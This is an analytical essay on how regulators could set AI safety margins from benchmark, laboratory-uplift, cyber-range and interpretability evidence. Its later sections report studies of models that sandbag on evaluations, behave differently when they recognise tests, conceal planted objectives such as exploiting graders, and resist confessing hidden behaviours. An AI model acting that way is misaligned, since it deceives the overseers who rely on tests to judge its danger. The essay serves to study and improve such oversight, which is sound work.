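AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, so a clean run is strong evidence against harms that occur at a 1% rate. At a 0.1% rate, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 and would lower officials' estimate of the chance of danger only from 20% to 16%. If a company can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't even halve the odds of danger when the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular biological or chemical danger is that rare, because nobody has reliably measured these rates. But she thinks that for any harm that rare, developers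 should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

The amount of evidence to demand depends on the stakes. In Kaur's formula, the required factor is the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, multiplied by the odds that the model is dangerous. If a bad release is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay and the odds are even, the developer needs a factor of 100. If the chance of danger is instead 20% (odds of 1 to 4), a factor of 25 is enough.

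These calculations concern how often a model gives harmful answers, which is not always what matters. At the 1% rate, one harmful answer in 520 prompts is evidence that the model is the safer of the two, since the dangerous one would give about five. But if the worry is whether a model can produce a working protocol for a weapon at all, a single answer that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive, and 519 harmless answers do little to offset it.

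### Better tests are worth more than bigger ones

Kaur's formula also covers tests in which people adapt their attacks as they go. Suppose a team of specialists, given a week, would get a harmful answer out of a dangerous model nine times in ten and out of a safe model one time in ten. The team is then nine times as likely to fail with a safe model as with a dangerous one, so a failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to below 3%. At the 0.1% rate, a benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction.

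Now suppose the team would succeed against the safe model 85% of the time, and against a dangerous model as often as before. A failure now shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent failures would together shift them less than the single failure in the first example. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough to make an attack a good test. A regulator also needs to know how often the attack succeeds against models that are acceptably safe.

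To measure its method's success rate against dangerous models, a company has to try the method on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Companies often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report the rate. Even a measured rate would overstate the method's success if the new model recognized the test and deliberately underperformed.

Her results also depend on the trials being roughly independent. Benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent prompts. At the 1% rate, the factor would drop from nearly 14 to just over two. Similarly, 100 messages from a specialist count as one trial if each builds on the last reply.

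The number of prompts needed also depends on which models are compared. If the acceptable model almost never gave harmful answers, instead of giving half as many, 69 clean prompts would be enough for a factor of two at the 1% rate. The prompts also have to resemble what attackers would try. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks looked quite unlike 9,089 real user queries, but she knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

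### An invented reduction schedule

The schedule below is invented, and a real regulator would have to justify every number in it. It covers one threat model, in which a person without laboratory training uses a chatbot to make and release a known pathogen. The default margin is 10.

When independent uncertainties multiply, the squares of their spreads add. The regulator can therefore treat the total, σ², as 100 points and divide them among the open questions. Evidence removes points, and the margin is 10 raised to the square root of the fraction of points that remains.

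| Open question | Points at the start | Removed by a first good study | Removed by a second study with a different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do test scores predict what a novice can do in a laboratory? | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Did the testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would? | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Will the safeguards hold? | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| How many people would try, and what has everyone missed? | 10 | 0 | 0 |

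The developer can't remove the last ten points, partly because it lacks governments' intelligence about malicious actors. These points keep the margin from falling below about 2.1. A study of the second question counts only if its likelihood ratio, measured with a reference model, favors safety by at least ten to one. A second study that shares the first one's main weakness earns only a quarter of its listed points.

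The developer whose best estimate is 2.5 in a million, with a limit of 10 in a million, begins with an assumed risk of 25 in a million. If its studies leave the best estimate unchanged, a laboratory trial with novices removes 30 points, which lowers the margin to 6.9 and the assumed risk to 17 in a million. Expert attacks on the model then remove another 20 points, which lowers the margin to 5.1 and the assumed risk to just under 13 in a million.

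The developer now repeats the laboratory trial with new volunteers. They have as little practice with chatbots as the first group, so the trial could again miss what a skilled user would achieve. The repeat therefore counts for 2.5 points instead of ten, and the assumed risk is still above 12 in a million. Finally, outside testers spend three months attacking the safeguards without finding a serious weakness. That removes 15 points, the margin falls to 3.7, and the model passes with an assumed risk of just over 9 in a million.

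If the first trial had instead doubled the best estimate to 5 in a million, no amount of further evidence about uncertainty would have been enough. Even with the margin at its floor, the assumed risk would be slightly over 10 in a million, so the developer would have to make the model safer or restrict its use.

### When cautious assumptions multiply

Setting a separate margin for each question and multiplying them gives a larger total than the regulator intends, because all four questions are unlikely to turn out badly at once. In the invented schedule, the separate 95% upper bounds are factors of about 4.3, 3.5, 2.8 and 2.1. Their product is 88, but the 95% bound on the combined uncertainty is only 10. With a margin of 88, the true risk has only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of exceeding the resulting figure, although the regulator meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance.

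*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect, also known as "creeping safety", and notes that it can be substantial when a model has many inputs. Critics have long accused the EPA of it. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* examines the agency's program for cleaning up toxic sites. The EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal, and the study argues that the agency's own guidance on inputs distorted that decision. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and argues that biased steps often inflate risk estimates by orders of magnitude.

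In reply, the National Academies appendix points out that when each input is extremely uncertain, its 95% bound may be no higher than its average. Stacking such bounds would not overstate the expected risk. The mathematics is correct, but it applies only when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of about 200, and the most uncertain input in the invented schedule is uncertain by a factor of 4.3.

A better defense of stacking is that the separate bounds may be too low. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* notes that scientists have not properly tested the assumptions behind the usual factors, including that the factors are independent. If overconfident experts had supplied 75th percentiles for all four questions in the schedule, the correct margin would be about 275, and the stacked margin of 88 would be too small. The estimates may also not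 be independent. If one hidden flaw, such as unskilled prompting, pushed them all in the same direction by a corresponding amount, 88 would be the right margin.

Analysts can avoid stacking by carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts gave ranges instead of single values, and a computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk. The regulator can then take the 95% bound once, at the end.

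Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They also used language models in place of experts, and the models' estimates were less uncertain than the humans' and often showed a smaller increase in risk from AI. A company that replaced its experts with language models might therefore get a lower best estimate and a smaller margin without learning anything new about its product.

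Stacking is still useful as a quick first check. *Aggregate Consumer Exposure and Risk Assessment in the EU* explains that chemical risk assessors often start with very cautious assumptions and refine them only if the product fails. A model that passed with a margin of 88 would not need a more careful calculation.

A regulator can also build in caution before it calculates a margin. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European food safety regulator, distinguishes caution in choosing what to protect against from caution about uncertainty in the answer. A regulator might assume an unusually capable novice, set a very low limit because it feared underestimating the risk, and then apply a tenfold margin for the same reason. It should decide where to apply caution so that it doesn't count the same concern twice.

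### How cautious the default should be

Some critics think companies are nowhere near cautious enough. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, published the paper as the three writers' own opinion. The paper found that no company stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or described how it would estimate that risk. It also found that several companies treated test scores as an upper limit on what a model could do, although a test can only establish a lower limit.

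More fundamentally, the authors object that companies guard only against dangers they have already thought of. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. The authors argue that a poorly understood risk should still count toward the total. They want companies to put a number on every risk, including any they may have missed, even if the number is a guess.

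Overlooked routes to disaster are a serious problem for any margin that multiplies the estimated risk. If the known routes add up to a risk of 1 in a million, a tenfold margin allows for 10 in a million, which would not cover an overlooked route with a risk of 100 in a million. The ten reserved points in the invented schedule have the same defect, since they only enlarge an estimate based on one known threat. A regulator would do better to add a separate allowance for unknown routes, though nobody has good data for setting it.

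However, a larger margin would not settle the whole disagreement. Collman and colleagues believe that disaster would be the most likely outcome if anyone built superintelligence with today's understanding. If the best estimate of the risk is that high, a developer would fail under any margin, so the argument with the companies is mainly about the estimate.

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, even if it considers such estimates too unreliable to publish. It may consider them unreliable because there have been few incidents to learn from, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either, and the reviewers wanted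 a maximum probability and severity for each kind of harm.

Raman and colleagues set numerical limits on capabilities instead of estimating the total risk. They provisionally treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Their halfway-to-expert limit applies only if the absolute increase is at least 10%. A company could already apply these figures. But 25 points is roughly where Anthropic had drawn an early-warning line, and Raman and colleagues did not calculate it from how wrong the tests might be.

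Raman and colleagues also recommend setting some limits without counting safeguards, because in early 2025 attackers could get around almost all of them. If the regulator in the invented schedule agreed, the 20 points for safeguards would become permanent, and the floor would rise from 2.1 to 3.5. However, they don't want every detectable increase in capability to count as intolerable, since that would punish companies for running sensitive tests.

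The limit can matter much more than the margin. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That 100,000-fold range is far larger than the roughly threefold difference between a margin of three and a margin of ten.

Companies can also change the result by choosing what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many companies measure only the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that their baselines differ. If each company compares its new model with a rival's latest, every release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. A regulator would have to set both the limit and the baseline for a margin of ten to mean the same thing at every company.

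## What can capability tests show, and how much effort is enough?

The developer in the invented schedule removed half of its 100 points with two studies: a laboratory trial with novices and a round of expert attacks on the model. Such studies justify that large a reduction only if they test the right thing and the testers try hard enough.

### From a threat model to a test

A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular actor could cause a particular harm. Evaluators identify the step that stops the actor today and test whether the AI model gets the actor past it. They also need to know how often comparable people get past that step without the model, since some would succeed anyway. Testing the wrong step can mislead. For example, a model could get a perfect score on a test of facts that anyone can look up and still add little danger.

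Suppose the actor is a person without laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus. They have to choose a virus, obtain materials, produce the virus in a laboratory and release it. Production is a likely obstacle because laboratory work depends on manual skill and troubleshooting that written instructions convey badly, and a written virology exam doesn't test whether someone can do that work.

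Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the software that normally blocks dangerous answers. The participants' main tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a stand-in virus, and they had to find their own methods.

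Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed that sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models seemed to help with parts of it. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

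A regulator that used the upper end of that interval would assume a factor of 2.6, nearly twice the best estimate. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished the tasks. It therefore deserves less weight than a planned analysis. The planned comparison of 4 with 5 is too small to support a firm conclusion. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate.

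The trial's result also reflects the user's skill as well as the model's ability. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and participants struggled to get accurate answers for their specific task. That struggle should count if the regulator is worried about an ordinary novice, who would have the same trouble, but the trial understates the danger from a determined novice with a year to practice. The models tested are also now well over a year old, so the trial can't show that today's much stronger models would help as little.

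Computer-based trials are easier to run than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people with no science background answer written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience attempt longer computer-based tasks. A study like this can show whether a model helps novices with planning and design, but not whether they could carry out the plan in a laboratory.

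A criminal who wants to take over a company's network can look up many hacking techniques, but a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines, which takes experts hours, days or weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises in single techniques, so a regulator who had seen only those results would have overestimated its ability to carry out a whole attack.

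By December the AI Security Institute had a much harder test network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. However, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

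These ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company, so they tend to overstate the danger. If a model fails one despite a serious effort, a regulator has good reason to be reassured. The ranges also lack a control group like the biology trial's. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long an expert would need, and it doesn't show how far an unskilled criminal would get without a model.

A model's average score can hide a rare success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with AISI to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the 32-step range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one successful run. On a real network, though, each failed run might alert the defenders, and this range did not penalize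 setting off alarms.

General-purpose benchmarks can't replace tests like these. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities that the EU's code lists. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, reasoning and social bias. Developers also run more specialized tests, but a company could not use the scores it usually advertises to justify a smaller safety margin for those three abilities.

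### The elicitation gap

A test shows what a model did for the testers, but someone with more skill or patience might get better results from it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get and the model's best possible performance. Testers can't measure this gap directly because they don't know what that best performance is, but they can see how much the results improve as they try harder.

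The easiest improvement is better prompting. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79% by adding "Let's think step by step" to its prompts. Anyone who had tested the model without that phrase would have badly underestimated it. The phrase matters much less now because developers have since trained models to reason this way by default.

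Testers can also give a model tools, such as software that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the practical progress in AI programming during 2025 came from such software, especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It criticizes METR for not testing models inside those products. The post relies on programmers' experience and doesn't measure how much of the gain came from the tools. If it is even partly right, better tools can make a model more dangerous after release without any change to the model itself.

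More computation per task also improves results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each attempt on the 32-step range a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with that budget. It was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. An attacker who could pay for a larger budget might therefore have had a higher success rate.

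Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. Testers also use versions of a model that don't refuse requests, because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have answered. For this reason, the British and American institutes switched off the safeguards of the American models they compared with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

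Results can go out of date within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in a later round the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that its success on the 32-step range rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one on the 32-step range nearly one time in five. Ten attempts are too few to measure a modest elicitation gap.

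### How much effort should earn a reduction

Appendix 3.2 of the EU's code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match the capabilities of potential misusers. A novice with a chatbot subscription can try many prompts and copy other people's tricks. A criminal gang can also build tools and pay for thousands of attempts. A government that has stolen a model's weights can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals, and so can many other people if the developer publishes the weights. A regulator should therefore specify which misuser it has in mind before deciding whether the testing was good enough. If a successful run costs $50, for example, testers who stop after a dozen runs have spent less than most gangs could afford.

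Matching today's attackers isn't quite enough, since attackers will have better tools next year. A regulator could also ask the developer to plot its results against effort and show that the curve has flattened. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks when testers spend $10 per task, 30% at $100 and 40% at $1,000. Each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points, so a group with $10,000 per task might reach 50%, and the testers haven't found a limit. If the scores had been 38%, 40% and 40%, more spending probably wouldn't have helped.

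A flat curve can still mislead. In April, Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range after getting stuck in the range's ordinary computer network. More attempts that ended at the same obstacle would have produced a flat curve without testing its ability to attack industrial equipment. Testers could guard against this by starting some runs beyond the obstacle. A curve also covers only the methods testers tried, so a new tool could make it rise again.

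The main reason to bring in outsiders is to check whether the developer has missed an easy improvement. If an independent team with the same access and budget can't beat the developer's results, the developer probably hasn't. As with any test, the regulator would still have to weigh the team's failure by its likelihood ratio.

These conditions could replace the vague phrase "a good study" in the invented schedule. To remove the 20 points for elicitation, a developer might have to test at the named attacker's budget and at ten times that budget, show that the extra effort added almost nothing, and then let an outside team try to do better. If the curve was still rising, the developer could remove fewer points or raise its best estimate to the level extrapolated from the curve for an attacker with a larger budget.

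### What companies promise and report

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies on how firmly they committed to several parts of this standard.

| Commitment | Scores |
|---|---|
| Match the effort of realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies 0% |
| Test at set intervals | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, seven companies 10% or less |
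| Allow for later gains from tools and fine-tuning | Anthropic and Microsoft 50%, seven companies 10% or less |
| Have outsiders vet or help design the tests | No company above 25% |
| Let outsiders repeat the tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |

The best companies nearly meet the standard on effort, but no company is close to meeting it on external testing. All 12 companies also scored zero on promising not to interfere with what external evaluators publish. However, the scores describe what the policies said in 2025, and a company can test more or less carefully than it promises.

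In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight companies reported about elicitation for a recent model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave details of their methods. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned". OpenAI, which has the highest score for its promises on elicitation, reported using modified versions of its model along with special software and prompts, but did not say which techniques it used in which tests. A regulator couldn't award points for this because it would not know whether the biology tests had received the same effort as the cybersecurity tests.

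The reported number of attempts also varied. Anthropic gave some virology results for five attempts per task, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind made between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. Such differences can greatly affect the results. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, a 46% chance in 12, and a 92% chance in 50. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends reporting results for numbers of attempts that testers fix in advance, which would also stop a company from choosing the most flattering number afterwards.

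### Models that underperform on purpose

So far, the elicitation gap has come from testers who don't try hard enough. A model might also sandbag, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To do this without a hidden signal from its trainers, it would have to recognize that it was being tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which frontier models behaved differently during evaluations and adjusted their performance to resemble that of weaker systems.

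Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging models. One team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others did not sandbag, but some behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

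In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining signals inside the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly: it missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, the team could also fine-tune the models. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

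Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team couldn't use it to tell them apart. But a regulator setting a margin mostly needs to know the most that a model can do, so the regulator can use the higher of the scores from before and after fine-tuning, whatever the reason for the increase.

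The method failed when the demonstrations came from a different task, so testers would need a correct example of each dangerous ability. They may not have one if no human can do the task. The exercise used short questions with clear answers and models built from a single older system. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than abilities that a model hides in pursuit of its own goals. They could not estimate how often the method would fail because they had only ten models, including those in a practice round.

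Evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both kinds of evidence deserve some credit, but the review depends on the written reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing, and the checklist depends on the developer answering truthfully.

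### When tests run out of room

A test that is too easy gives little information, even if the model is honest and the tester is diligent. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. This can happen quickly. Within eight months of the first complete solution of AISI's 32-step range, two models were solving a much harder AISI range every time. A perfect score raises the estimate of danger, but the next model can't score higher, even if it is far more capable.

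METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A regulator that used the upper end would have to assume a time horizon 5.5 times the best estimate, even though careless testing was not the cause of the uncertainty.

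The human task times behind METR's horizons may add further error. METR takes these times from people's successful attempts, or from a guess where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them, as large as the normal variation between people, would multiply or divide a model's horizon by 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A regulator could therefore rely on the trend to decide how often to retest, but should be much warier of using one model's horizon to set its margin.

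Buffers should also not be simple multiples of the horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A buffer of ten times the horizon would give little protection for a model with a 3-minute horizon and much more for one with a 30-minute horizon.

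In a November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But newer models came out as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

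Those open-ended abilities matter for the risk that AI will speed up its own development, but no program can check whether a research idea is good. People have to judge each answer, which is slow, and they may disagree. Paying people to attempt longer tasks is also expensive, so evaluators will more often have to guess how hard those tasks are. More funding for testing would help with both problems, but it would have to keep growing just to maintain current accuracy.

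### Letting the margin grow back

A margin that covers uncertainty should grow when the uncertainty grows. In the invented schedule, the developer finished with a margin of 3.7 and an assumed risk of just over 9 in a million, under a limit of 10. Suppose a year later someone releases software that makes the same model far more capable, so the original expert attacks no longer match what criminals can do. The regulator restores the 20 points that those attacks removed. The margin rises to 5.3 and the assumed risk to about 13 in a million, so the model no longer passes, through no fault of the developer.

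A developer could reasonably object that it can't plan a business around a reduction that other people's inventions may cancel. The regulator could meet much of this objection by giving each reduction an expiry date and listing in advance what would end it sooner, such as a new tool that beats the accepted results by a stated amount. Microsoft already commits to retest its models at least every six months to account for new tools and fine-tuning methods. The developer would also need time to respond. The EU's code allows six months to replace a lost reference model, but that would be a long wait if a new tool made an attack much easier.

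Saturation calls for a different rule. When a test becomes too easy for new models, an older model's result is still as good as it was, so that model can keep its reduction. Its successor, even if similar, should start from the default margin on that question until the developer has a test that the successor can fail. This rule would give developers a reason to pay for harder tests before they need them.

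Restoring a safety margin works only if the developer still has some control over the model. Moonshot planned to make Kimi K3's weights public within two weeks of the model's launch. After that, even if a regulator restored the full margin, the developer couldn't add safeguards to the copies people had downloaded. For models like this, the margin at release would have to allow for several years of improvement in tools, and the developer would have to justify any reduction with evidence that accounts for future attackers.

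## What can interpretability add?

If the company's model sandbagged on the virology questions, more behavioral tests of the same kind might not reveal it, because they measure only the model's answers. Interpretability researchers study its internal workings, and they might find signs that it had recognized the test or had worked out the right answer before writing a wrong one.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists such "mechanistic" evidence among seven kinds that a safety case can use, alongside test results, expert judgment and data from real use. In the invented reduction schedule, an interpretability study could serve as the second elicitation study, worth ten points if its design really differs from the first. A regulator would therefore need to know how often interpretability tools miss problems, and whether they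 miss the same ones as behavioral tests.

### Probes, learned features and steering

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one stage of the calculation to the next. Researchers can read or change these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one known thing in a model's activations. Researchers might record activations while the model reads hundreds of obvious test questions and hundreds of ordinary requests, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. In a safety case, the probe could help answer a narrow question, such as whether the model treated the virology exam as a test. Probes need little enough compute to run on every conversation. But a probe won't find things it wasn't trained to detect, and it may have learned some other difference between the two sets, such as how formal the language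 was.

Learned features can help researchers find problems that nobody thought to look for. Researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to break each list of activations down into a few "features" drawn from a very large set. They, or another AI model, then label each feature from the texts that activate it. If a feature labeled "deliberate mistakes" were active throughout the virology exam, the company would have a good reason to investigate. The labels are interpretations, though, and the features never capture everything in the activations.

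With steering, researchers change a model's activations to test whether they cause a behavior. They typically record activations for pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and add the difference while the model is running. The company could suppress whatever seems to represent "this is a test" and give the exam again. If the score rose from 30% to 70%, the first score understated the model's ability, and the regulator could use the higher one. If the score stayed the same, either the model hadn't been holding back or the company had suppressed the wrong thing.

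Some newer tools translate activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training.

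### Why a different kind of error is valuable

Suppose a behavioral test misses one dangerous model in ten and a weaker interpretability tool misses four in ten. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, only four dangerous models in 100 will get past both. If we ignore false alarms, clean results from both would multiply the odds that a model is safe by 25, compared with ten for the behavioral test alone. If the tool instead fails on every model that fools the behavioral test, it adds nothing to that test.

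More behavioral testing may be unable to provide that extra factor. Kaur points out that once a model recognizes a test, it may follow a single strategy from then on. All the results then depend on that strategy, so the company can't uncover what it hides by combining more tests. A tool that reads activations might get around this limit, because it doesn't rely only on what the model writes.

Behavioral audits also work best on models that reveal their reasons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an AI auditor look for them. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often the auditor found the bias without looking inside the model (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) varied whether models explained themselves truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting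 the model worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. Some of those tools helped when explanations were missing or misleading.

Newer models write out less of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how models work to projects that could improve safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of incidents. The need for evidence from inside models is growing, but this doesn't make interpretability tools more accurate.

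### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can test interpretability tools in blind audits of models with planted problems, as Taylor and colleagues did with sandbagging. In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues described a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that graded it and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The result is some evidence for interpretability, though the training data may have helped as much as the weights did. Four teams and one model are also far too few to estimate how often an audit would miss a problem.

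Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Some models flattered users, some invented citations, and some subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

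The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best behavioral tool, which had a second AI write many passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. None of the internal tools did as well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Steering models toward honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the auditor.

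Learned features did help in some cases. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor, Haiku, spotted this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with learned features, which prompted it to ask about AI policy. But two of the behavioral tools led it to the answer in 15 of 16 runs. Internal tools also tended to help most on models that behavioral tools handled well, and to fail on the hard ones. This gives little support to the hope that the two methods make different errors. A more capable auditor might do better with the same internal evidence, since Haiku often failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess.

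These success rates limit how strongly a clean audit can count as evidence of safety. A method that misses 42% of problems can't shift the odds toward safety by more than a factor of 2.4, even if it never raises a false alarm, and the invented schedule requires a factor of ten. If the regulator initially thought a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, a clean result would lower that chance to between 9% and 10% at best. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, the factor is at most about 1.3.

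### Planted and natural problems

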